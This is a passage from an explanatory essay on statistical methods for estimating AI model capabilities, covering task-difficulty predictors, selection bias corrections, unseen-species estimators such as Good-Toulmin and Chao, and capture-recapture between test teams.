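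### Why a high score can hide poor predictions

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that an AUC of this kind can be high even when the difficulty estimates are useless, because predicting that strong agents succeed more often than weak ones is enough to raise it. When every task in the paper's data was given the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this can't show which tasks within a benchmark are harder.

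Differences between models don't help an evaluator who is asking about only one model. If she assigned every task the same difficulty, she would score 0.5. Ge and colleagues did improve on their baseline, but their score of 0.84 probably overstates how well she could tell which tasks that model can do.

Krsteski and Meyer instead measured how well they could rank the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. Their data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas including web browsing, office work, mathematics and hacking. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. For tasks from known benchmarks, predictions from their full set of features reached 0.40, compared with 0.09 for predictions from the length of the task's description.

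The most useful single group of features measured uncertainty. One language model wrote out its reasoning about a task, and the researchers recorded how uncertain a smaller model's predictions were for each next word of that reasoning. They estimate that this takes about 4 million tokens for a 100-task benchmark, compared with 100 million for running each task ten times.

A correlation of 0.40 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one task. Krsteski and Meyer give both the raw and the standardized difficulty of two SWE-bench Verified tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 units across the benchmark. A predictor with a correlation of 0.40 would reduce the uncertainty about a task's difficulty only from 2.5 units to about 2.3. In the earlier example, an uncertainty of 2.3 units instead of 1 would widen the range around the 27% prediction from 12%–50% to 4%–79%.

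The predictor gave those same two tasks almost the same difficulty, close to the benchmark's average, but agents solved one 9% of the time and the other 72%. An OpenAI audit had flagged the first for missing information in its instructions and discussed the second as a case of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the answer in training. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using such gaps between predicted and actual success to find faulty tasks. A predictor trained on faulty tasks will also count some of their faults as difficulty.

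An alternative is to estimate a task's difficulty from the time a person would need. Ge and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and others that Rasch difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Krsteski and Meyer found a looser relationship across their benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.42 when they used difficulty to predict human time.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

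A single difficulty number can't show that a task needs a lot of chemistry and very little arithmetic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several fields of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

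A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 AI models, the researchers then trained a predictor on the ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used only the text of the question, one based on word embeddings and the other a small Llama model with extra training. The table gives the average AUC when they hid different parts of the data:

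| What the researchers hid | Ratings on the scales | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The AUC was calculated separately for each AI model, so differences between models can't inflate it. All three methods did well on random questions. On unfamiliar benchmarks, however, the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because they relied on quirks of the known benchmarks that don't carry over to others.

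Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. For predictions based on ratings on the scales, the gap was about 1 percentage point for random questions, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. Good calibration is more useful than a high AUC for estimating the share of tasks a model can solve. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each of 100 tasks a 30% chance, the model should solve about 30 of them, even if the predictions don't show which ones. But a small average gap doesn't guarantee a small gap on every new benchmark, where the predictions may all be too high or all too low.

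The predictor worked less well for models trained to reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC dropped from 0.85 on random questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it dropped only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think results were weaker on new tasks and benchmarks mainly because the training data cover too few combinations of demands. They also point to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. All 15 models are now very old, and far fewer of the questions would be difficult for current ones.

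### Familiar benchmarks and new kinds of task

The methods in the other two studies also did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. Ge and colleagues trained their method on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth. When the language model's ratings were the only description of each task, the AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.778 to 0.743 on GSO. The lower scores still beat the baselines of 0.571 and 0.637 but were far below the ceiling of about 0.91. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate. All four benchmarks consist of programming and other command-line work, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method would work on other kinds of tasks, such as legal work.

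Krsteski and Meyer's rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.23 when they left out whole benchmarks. In a comparison of regression methods, their usual method ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones. Guessing would order 50% correctly.

Testing a method on familiar tasks may be a poor way to choose one for new tasks. In that comparison, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the highest rank correlation on known benchmarks (0.48) but the lowest on unseen ones (0.13). Ordinary linear regression did best on unseen benchmarks (0.30), despite having the lowest correlation on known ones (0.45). Its results also varied a lot between unseen benchmarks (standard deviation 0.23), so on some of them its ordering may have been no better than chance.

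An evaluator should test her predictor by hiding whole categories of tasks that differ from the rest in the same way that her untried tasks differ from her tried ones. If all the tried tasks are programming and the untried ones are legal, hiding a random fifth of the programming tasks would make the predictor look much more accurate than it is on legal tasks.

### Borrowing from other models

Ecologists who survey many species often fit one occupancy model to all of them. They estimate separate parameters for each species but assume that these come from a common distribution. If most woodland birds avoid small patches, a species that observers have seen only twice probably avoids them too. Results from many AI models tested on the same tasks can similarly help predict how a new model would do, and the Rasch model is a simple way to combine them.

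Predicting an agent's success works well when other agents have already attempted the task. Ge and colleagues modeled an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the agent software around it. They then predicted results for held-out combinations of models and software that each appeared elsewhere in the data. The AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the ceilings of 0.95 and 0.94. Much of the information came from how often other agents had solved each task, which alone gave AUCs of 0.85 and 0.84.

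The method can't estimate the ability of a language model that is absent from the data, so the evaluator has to run a new model on some tasks first, though a small number can be enough. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues' predicted abilities for new combinations were off by 0.79 units on average before any attempts. An evaluator who started with almost no information and picked tasks at random needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. An error of that size would move the 27% prediction to 14% or 45%.

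Using a single number for each model's ability assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models four attempts each at finding and repairing security flaws in 250 software projects. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 64%, so their Rasch abilities would be nearly equal. But Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. No model was best in every class of security flaw.

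One model's results can help predict another's. Opus solved 79% of the tasks overall. Calculated from these counts, its success rate was 91% on tasks that Astra had solved and 49% on tasks that Astra had failed four times. Someone who knew only Astra's results could therefore have made better predictions for Opus, but would have been wrong to assume that Opus would fail the tasks that Astra failed.

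Borrowing can also work badly for whole benchmarks. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) predicts a new model's score from its answers to a few questions and other models' stored answers. The researchers tested several methods by leaving out one family of models at a time. The Rasch model did much worse than all the other methods on WMT-14, a translation benchmark.

### A hacking test that broke the pattern

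New models sometimes succeed where every earlier result suggested they would fail. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier test networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into it in every attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that two newer OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

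Other hacking tests would not have led an evaluator to expect this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several groups of tasks. The last column converts each change into units of ability on the Rasch scale:

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
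| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

If a single ability number described both models well, the gains would be roughly equal across groups. They wouldn't match exactly, because each group mixes tasks of different difficulty, but a range from 0.9 to 2.3 is wide. The labels are also a poor guide to how difficult tasks are for models, as Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones. Neither model solved any task in a fourth FrontierCyber group, Elite.

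Suppose Sol would have broken into Zero Energy on 5% of tries. CyScenarioBench is probably the closest match because it tests complete attacks. Its gain of 1.4 units would have raised the chance to 17%, and the largest gain in the table would have raised it to only 36%. But 11 successes in 11 runs imply a success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence, which would take a gain of about 4 units.

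The jump may have been smaller than that. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol's true success rate was 20%, a gain of 2.5 units would be enough. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, so the task was easier than described, and no predictor working from task descriptions could have allowed for that.

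Past results may also have been a poor guide because the test was designed differently. The institute had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks, but not into Zero Energy. A regression could not have estimated how much harder the task would be without such a route, because no earlier results came from networks that lacked one. The institute says both successful models did original security research of a kind it had not seen in its ranges before, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools.

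The errors have also tended to be underestimates. According to Thesis9, the institute repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. An evaluator who predicts a new model's results from those of older models should check how far off her previous predictions were and in which direction. If they were usually too low, she should raise her new predictions or at least extend the upper end of their range.

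### Correcting for the choice of tasks

All these methods use data from tasks that somebody chose to test. If that choice depended only on features in the regression, such as task length, the regression already corrects for selective testing. If the choice also depended on other factors, or the evaluator doesn't trust the regression, the evaluator has three further options.

An evaluator can weight each tested task by one divided by its chance of being tested. Suppose a list has 100 tasks that a computer can grade and 100 that need a human grader. Evaluators tested 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The model solved 60 of the 80 and 5 of the 20, which is 65% of the tested tasks. Each success in the first group has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each in the second has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The weighted total is 75 + 25 = 100 successes, or an estimated 50% of the full list.

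The estimate is noisy because one more success in the second group would raise it by five tasks. It is also wrong if the evaluators tested the 20 tasks that looked easiest for the model, because tasks in the same group then had different chances of being tested, depending on how likely the model was to succeed at them.

Statisticians call this preferential sampling. The standard treatment is a 2010 paper by Peter Diggle, Raquel Menezes and Ting-li Su, *Geostatistical Inference under Preferential Sampling*. It deals with problems such as measuring pollution when scientists put more monitors where they expect more of it. Diggle, Menezes and Su model the choice of places and the measurements together, so that the chance of sampling a place can depend on the pollution there.

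A simple version for tasks needs one extra number, the selection ratio. This is how many times higher the odds of being tested are for a task the model can do than for a similar task it can't do. Bayes' theorem then gives

Odds that the model can do an untested task = odds for a tested task / selection ratio

Suppose evaluators tested 50 of 100 similar tasks and the model can do 60% of those, so the odds are 1.5:

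| Selection ratio | Share able, untested tasks | Share able, all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (evaluators favoured tasks it can't do) | 75% | 68% |
| 1 (no preference) | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |
| 4 | 27% | 44% |

Evaluators can't work out the ratio from results on the tested tasks. Pollution researchers can learn something about it from where the monitors are, if they assume that pollution varies smoothly from place to place. Evaluators have a harder time saying which tasks are neighbours, and two tasks with almost the same description can differ greatly in difficulty. They will usually have to ask the people who chose the tasks how they did it, pick a plausible range of ratios and report the resulting range of estimates.

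The most reliable correction is to run the model on a random sample of the untried tasks. If it solves 9 of 30, the 95% interval for the share of untried tasks it would solve under the same conditions is about 15% to 49%. This interval is valid regardless of why nobody had tried the tasks. The evaluator can also use the sample to check the predictor. If the predictor had given those 30 tasks an average 45% chance of success, it was about 15 points too high, and the evaluator can lower its predictions for the other untried tasks by roughly that much.

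She must not replace drawn tasks that turn out to be awkward to run. If 10 of the 30 can't be graded and the model solves 9 of the other 20, its success rate on all 30 could be anywhere from 30% (9 of 30) to 63% (19 of 30). Replacing the 10 with tasks that are easier to grade would hide this uncertainty and bring back the original bias.

### When nobody has tested a whole class of tasks

Most of these methods depend on having at least a few results from every class of tasks on the list. If the model has never attempted any legal tasks, for example, this is what remains:

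| Method | What happens with no results from the class |
|---|---|
| Regression on task features | Gives an estimate, but assumes that features such as length affect legal tasks as they affect the others |
| Results from other models | Work if others have attempted legal tasks and the new model follows their pattern |
| Weighting | Fails, because the chance of being tested is zero and the weight would be 1/0 |
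| Modelling the choice of tasks | Gives an estimate that depends almost entirely on its assumptions |
| Random sample of untried tasks | Works if it includes legal tasks that evaluators can run and grade |

Weighting can fail without warning when a class of tasks has no attempts. Software that calculates weights only for tested tasks will not detect the missing class. It will produce an ordinary-looking percentage for the other classes, which a reader may take to cover the whole list.

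Sometimes an evaluator can't test a random sample of tasks, because they are illegal or dangerous to run or because no one can judge the results. She then has to extrapolate from other classes of tasks, but she can measure how large her errors tend to be. She leaves out the classes she has results for one at a time, predicts each one's success rate from the rest, and compares the prediction with the actual rate. If these predictions are typically wrong by 20 percentage points, a prediction of 40% for the untested class should become a range of at least 20% to 60%. Even this range assumes that the untested class is no more unusual than the others.

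Where testing is possible, trying a few tasks can be more informative than improving the predictor. If a model makes one attempt at each of ten randomly chosen legal tasks and fails them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its average success rate on such tasks, at that level of effort, is below 26%. A predictor trained on programming tasks might have predicted a 60% success rate for the same kind of task.

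## Estimating abilities missing from the task list

A random sample of untried tasks can include only those that somebody has written down. A list based on earlier hacking tests, for example, might not have included the original security research that GPT-6 Astra did in the Zero Energy test. Statisticians can estimate how many kinds of thing nobody has seen yet from the number of kinds that turned up once, twice, three times and so on, or from the overlap between two separate searches.

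### Butterflies caught only once

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and counted how many species he had caught once, twice and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Fisher gave an answer, and in 1956 I. J. Good and George Toulmin improved on it with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts Corbet's counts. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce the counts, and the last column here keeps a running total:

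| Times caught | Species | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 118 |
| 2 | 74 | 44 |
| 3 | 44 | 88 |
| 4 | 24 | 64 |
| 5 | 29 | 93 |
| 6 | 22 | 71 |
| 7 | 20 | 91 |
| 8 | 19 | 72 |
| 9 | 20 | 92 |
| 10 | 15 | 77 |
| 11 | 12 | 89 |
| 12 | 14 | 75 |
| 13 | 6 | 81 |
| 14 | 12 | 69 |
| 15 | 6 | 75 |

The total ends at 75, which is the predicted number of new species.

To see why this works, take a species that the traps catch λ times in two years on average. If catches come at random, the chance of catching none on the first trip and at least one on the second is

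e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

The first term, λe^(−λ), is the chance of catching the species exactly once on the first trip. The next is the chance of catching it exactly twice, and so on. If we add these terms up over all species, the expected number of new species is the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on, so Corbet didn't need to know λ for any species.

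Write f1 for the number of kinds seen once, f2 for the number seen twice, and t for the length of the new search divided by the length of the old one. The general formula is

New kinds = t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − …

For one more year of trapping, t is 0.5 and the Good–Toulmin formula predicts 45 new species. For four more years, t is 2 and it predicts 8,388. Leaving out the last row of the table changes the second prediction to minus 188,220, because when t is above 1, its powers magnify chance variation in the later rows. The formula is reliable only when the new search is no longer than the old one.

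### The next observation and the total

Good and Alan Turing found a simpler estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, which is f1/n after n observations. If you set aside one of Corbet's specimens at random, its species is missing from the rest of the collection only if he caught that species once, which is true of 118 specimens. The table covers 2,029 specimens, so the estimated chance that his next butterfly would be a new species is at most 5.8%. The table omits any species he caught more than 15 times, and including those specimens would lower the estimate.

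The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the number of kinds still unseen, which *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) gives as

Unseen kinds ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

For the butterflies, the formula gives 118² / 148, or about 94 missed species. If all the rare species were equally easy to catch, we could use the ratio of species caught twice to species caught once to work out how easy they were to catch, and from that how many Corbet had missed. In practice, the species he missed tend to be harder to catch than those he caught once, so he probably missed more than 94. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to automated software testing, notes that a version of Chao's formula is an unbiased estimate when the very rare kinds have about the same chance of detection. Otherwise it is only a lower bound, and even the bound can be wrong by chance in a small sample.

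Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model 500 open-ended assignments and records one ability that each reveals. She finds 120 different abilities, 40 of which appear once and 20 twice. The chance that the next assignment reveals a new one is about 40/500, or 8%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a limit on the average bias of this estimate that works out to 0.4 percentage points here, though chance can move a single estimate by more. Chao's formula gives an estimate of at least 40 unseen abilities, for a total of at least 160.

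There is no matching upper limit. The 8% could come from 400 unseen abilities that each appear in 0.02% of assignments, or from 10,000 that each appear in 0.0008%. In another 500 assignments, the evaluator should expect about 38 new abilities in the first case and 40 in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statisticians who estimate a total must assume a minimum probability for every kind that exists. An evaluator worried about rare, dangerous abilities has no good basis for choosing that minimum.

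### How many theorems a model can name

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this approach to language models with a method called KnowSum. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, they sent each model 30,000 prompts and asked for 20 theorems each time.
2. Check each answer against outside sources and throw out invented ones. They used Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites for theorems, and a medical database for diseases.
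3. Group different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice and so on.
5. Use those counts to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many further answers.

The table gives some of the results, all for models that are now very old:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
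| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's estimated total is higher because more of the theorems it named appeared rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues consider this reassuring, since GPT-4o had more training data. They conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge.

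Other rows are less convincing as measures of knowledge. Llama 3 3B, a small model, named more than eight times as many theorems as the far stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most likely explanation is that Claude gave much the same list each time. Li and colleagues also found that clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. Rewording the prompt doesn't teach a model any theorems, so each estimated total applies only to the way the model was asked.

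### A hundredfold prediction

Since the Good–Toulmin formula fails for t above 1, KnowSum uses a smoothed version. Orlitsky and colleagues explain the smoothing as cutting off the alternating sum at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. The sum tends to be too high after one term and too low after the next, so many of the errors cancel. In KnowSum's version, the weight on kinds seen s times is

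−(−t)^s × chance of at least s successes in k tries, each with probability 1/(t + 1)

where k is a setting that the user chooses. With t at 100 and k at 6, the weight on theorems seen once falls from 100 to 5.8, and the weight on theorems seen twice goes from −10,000 to −14.3.

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothing works well beyond t = 1, but only up to a multiple of the logarithm of n, the sample size. KnowSum collected up to 600,000 theorem names per model, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. The proof doesn't specify the multiple, so the limit may not be exactly 13, but t = 100 is far beyond that scale. The proof's bound on the squared error, as a share of the largest possible squared error, is proportional to n^(−1/t). Leaving out a constant, the bound is 0.01 when t is 3 and 0.88 when t is 100. Always guessing half the maximum would guarantee 0.25.

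This guarantee covers the worst possible distribution, and theorem names may be easier to predict than that. Li and colleagues checked their method by hiding part of the data, and the estimates closely matched the hidden results. But they only tested factors up to 3, so they have no evidence that the hundredfold estimates are accurate.

Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates stopped rising at around 80. The formula would level off with any data, so a plateau isn't evidence that a model has run out of theorems. When t is large and k is fixed, the weights settle at fixed values, which for k = 6 are 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1. The estimate then stops growing however many theorems remain. The smoothed formula levels off on Corbet's table at 270 new species when k is 6, 805 when k is 8 and 2,508 when k is 10, though Li and colleagues report that their own estimates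 changed much less with k, which they chose by testing on hidden data.

The 600,000 answers aren't independent either, because a model listing 20 theorems avoids repeating itself. Eriksson (2026) argues in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that for data like these, it is more plausible to treat whole batches as independent, such as a day's catch of butterflies or a pack of trading cards. If each list is treated as a batch, KnowSum has 30,000 independent observations per model.

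Eriksson also separates two questions that are easy to confuse, namely how much one could ever discover and how much one will discover in a search of a given length. For searches far longer than the original, an answer even to the second requires an extra assumption. A common choice is a power law, under which the share of kinds seen only once, α, stays constant as the search goes on. If S is the number of kinds seen so far, then

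New kinds = S × [(1 + t)^α − 1]

Suppose an evaluator has seen 1,000 abilities, 300 of them only once and 105 of them twice. Under a power law, she should expect 231 new ones from another search of the same length and about 3,000 from one a hundred times as long, and the number would keep growing without limit. For the same counts, Chao's formula gives at least 429 unseen abilities. Each answer is correct under its own assumption, so an evaluator publishing either should state that assumption and the length of search.

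### Naming a theorem and using it

Even a perfect estimate would count only the abilities that the sampling process would eventually reveal, and these differ in two ways from what the model can do.

First, the process may miss things the model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, so these cases may not count as abilities. But a different prompt might get the model to produce some of these answers, and counts from the original prompt don't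 indicate how many.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short instructions that improve a model's performance when added to a prompt, drawing on web searches, a language model's suggestions and the output of another prompt-writing method. They then used Chao's formula to estimate how many useful instructions they had not found, and a fitted curve to estimate how much those would help. The predictions had negligible error up to eight instructions ahead. Evaluators could use the same approach to judge whether more work on prompts is worthwhile. However, the estimate covers only what those three sources would eventually supply, and leaves out changes such as a prompt's overall tone.

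Second, naming a theorem does not show that a model can use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, which are also old, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and equally often when asked to edit an example. They also misjudged about 27% of the examples they were shown, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

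Li and colleagues accept that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. An evaluator could test a random sample of the named theorems by setting problems that need them. If GPT-4o could use 60% of the 702 theorems it named, that would be about 420. The percentage might be lower for the estimated 487 unseen theorems, because a model probably knows a theorem less well if it rarely mentions it.

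Counting the abilities that the model has used successfully would be better. Each observation would then be a checked success on an open-ended task, and each kind would be a method the model used. But somebody has to decide when two successes show the same ability. If every proof counts as its own kind, every kind appears once and the chance that the next is new is always 100%. If all proofs count as one kind, the chance is zero. Biologists mostly agree on the boundaries between butterfly species, but the evaluator has to choose the boundaries between abilities, as with the size of tasks on a task list. Li and colleagues call the automatic sorting of proofs by technique an open problem.

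### When new uses stop appearing

Evaluators can also look for abilities they hadn't thought of in records of ordinary use. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations with Claude from one week in February to the work tasks in O*NET. Almost all of the tasks had appeared in an earlier sample, and far fewer were new than in the previous report. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%.

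If a sample contains few new tasks, the Good–Turing estimate implies that the next conversation will probably involve a familiar one. This prediction is sound for the same kinds of user. It doesn't show that Claude has reached the limit of what it can do, because its users may keep bringing it the same kinds of work.

Anthropic's observations clearly depend on who is using Claude. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer service, partly because many students were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. People who had signed up at least six months earlier brought harder tasks than newer users. They were also about 3 percentage points more likely to succeed at the same tasks, as judged by Claude. If a hospital network or a group of chemists signed up next month, new tasks could appear without any change in the model. A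 legal change could have the same effect, as it did for prescription renewals in Utah.

The O*NET catalogue also limits the result. It has a fixed number of tasks, so a count of the tasks seen so far must eventually level off. The Economic Index files conversations under these tasks, so it has no category for uses of Claude that aren't part of any occupation. It can show which listed tasks people have not yet brought to Claude, but it is poorly suited to finding abilities missing from the list.

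Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by recruiting people who would not otherwise use the model and letting them choose what to try. If experts from ten unfamiliar fields find many new abilities in a few days, then discoveries had levelled off more because of who was using the model than because of the model's limits.

### Two teams searching separately

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a later catch is marked. Two test teams can use this method, called capture–recapture, by comparing what they found.

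Suppose two teams search independently for abilities that aren't on the task list. Team A finds 30 and Team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the abilities there are to find, its 24 must be 40% of the total, which is therefore 60:

Total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The teams found 42 different abilities between them, so both missed an estimated 18. A standard correction for small numbers, Chapman's formula, is

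(30 + 1) × (24 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 58.6

The 95% interval around that figure is wide, from about 42 to 75.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a design after several inspectors have read it. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), the first study covered 13 review sessions, but nobody could check its estimates because the true number of faults was not known for any session.

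False findings and missed matches both raise the estimate. If Team B also reports six abilities that turn out to be scoring errors, its list grows from 24 to 30 and the estimated total rises from 60 to 75. If the teams instead describe four of their 12 shared findings so differently that nobody notices they are the same, the estimate rises from 60 to 90 (30 × 24 / 8).

A more serious problem is that some abilities are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 100 unlisted abilities, 50 obvious and 50 obscure, and that two teams working independently each find 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. On average, each team finds 45, with 32.5 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 62. Together the teams have found 57.5, so they seem to have missed only about 5, but they have missed more than 42. The estimate is too low because both teams found mostly obvious abilities,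 and the large overlap made their searches look nearly complete.

The opposite error occurs if the teams divide up the work. If one team searches for hacking abilities and the other for abilities in biology, their findings will have almost nothing in common, and the estimated total will be far too high.

An evaluator can show how much this matters by multiplying the estimated number missed by an assumed odds ratio. The ratio is 1 if the teams' findings are independent, and above 1 if each team is more likely to find an ability that the other found. In the first example, a ratio of 2 would raise the number missed from 18 to 36 and the total from 60 to 78. In the example with obscure abilities, the ratio would have to be nearly 9 to give the true total. The evaluator can't tell from the lists which ratio is right. A third team would help reveal some kinds of dependence, but the estimate would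 still need an assumption about all three teams that no data could test.

### An estimate that fails without warning

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture–recapture where the true answer was known. It counted an AI agent's actions instead of its abilities, and several incomplete logs replaced the test teams. The overlap between the logs gives an estimate of how many actions none of them recorded.

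The first experiments used three records of each agent's work: a trace from its own software, a log from the gateway that its requests passed through, and a comparison of the system before and after. Theodoro deleted entries from complete records to simulate loss. When every entry was equally likely to be deleted, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions 95% of the time.

Theodoro then made loss one-fifth more likely for actions that the before-and-after comparison couldn't show. The interval now contained the true number only 19% of the time, or 25% in a repeat with different random deletions. It was barely wider than before, and nothing else in the output revealed the problem. When loss was four-fifths more likely for those actions, the interval contained the true number 91% of the time, but it was about 1,900 actions wide instead of 39, too wide to be of much use.

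The same thing could happen with test teams. If the abilities that two teams tend to miss are also slightly harder for a third team to find, the estimate will be too low, but its interval will look normal.

In a later experiment with real losses, Theodoro shut down and restarted the relays that carried two of the logs while agents' recorded sessions were replayed. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them as misses lowers the figure to 90%. These results depended on the record of the system's final state, which the shutdowns didn't affect. When the estimate used only the two logs that failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

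A second team adds most when it would fail for different reasons from the first. Two teams that use the same agent software, similar prompts and the same token limit are likely to miss the same abilities. A team of specialists working by hand would probably complement an automated search better than a second automated search would.

Matching findings is also harder for abilities than for actions. In one of Theodoro's test environments, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 95% to 40% when records were matched by what each action did instead of by identification number. Abilities have no identification numbers, so the teams have to match them by description. They should agree on matching rules before they compare lists, and have someone who doesn't know the running total apply them.

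Theodoro concludes that researchers have to review how the records are made to check whether the conditions for a reliable count hold, because the estimate itself doesn't show when they fail. Before testing, the two teams should therefore ask which tools, prompts and ideas they share, and whether there are abilities neither could find. The 18 abilities that the formula adds don't include any that need a laboratory instrument neither team has.

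## Putting one estimate together, checking it and reporting it

Abilities missing from the task list need a separate estimate, but an evaluator can work from a single log of attempts for the tasks on the list. The invented example below starts with such a log and ends with a short report.

The list has 1,000 tasks. A computer can grade the 400 in group A, while the 600 in group B need an expert to read each answer, so the evaluator has tested far more of group A:

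| | Tasks | Tried | Solved | Share of tried tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 160 | 72 | 45% |
| Group B | 600 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 40% |

She picked tasks at random within each group, gave the model five attempts at each, and confirmed at least one real success on every solved task. The model succeeded 160 times across the 80 solved tasks. As in the earlier occupancy example, this implies that if the model can do a task, it has a 0.89 chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

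### From 80 tasks to 337

The same log supports very different answers:

| Method | Tasks the model can do |
|---|---|
| Count only the demonstrated tasks | 80 |
| Ignore the groups and correct for missed detections | About 450 |
| Keep the groups apart, without the correction | 300 |
| Keep the groups apart and correct for missed detections | About 337 |

The last row comes from two short calculations:

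Group A: 400 × 0.45 / 0.89 = 202

Group B: 600 × 0.20 / 0.89 = 135

The 450 is too high because group A, on which the model does better, supplied 80% of the tried tasks but makes up only 40% of the list. *Designing occupancy studies* (MacKenzie and Royle, 2005) recommends the same treatment for ponds or forest plots in different habitats, analysing each habitat separately and then combining the results. It also warns that if researchers pick sites haphazardly, applying the results to the whole region takes a "leap of faith" with no statistical theory behind it.

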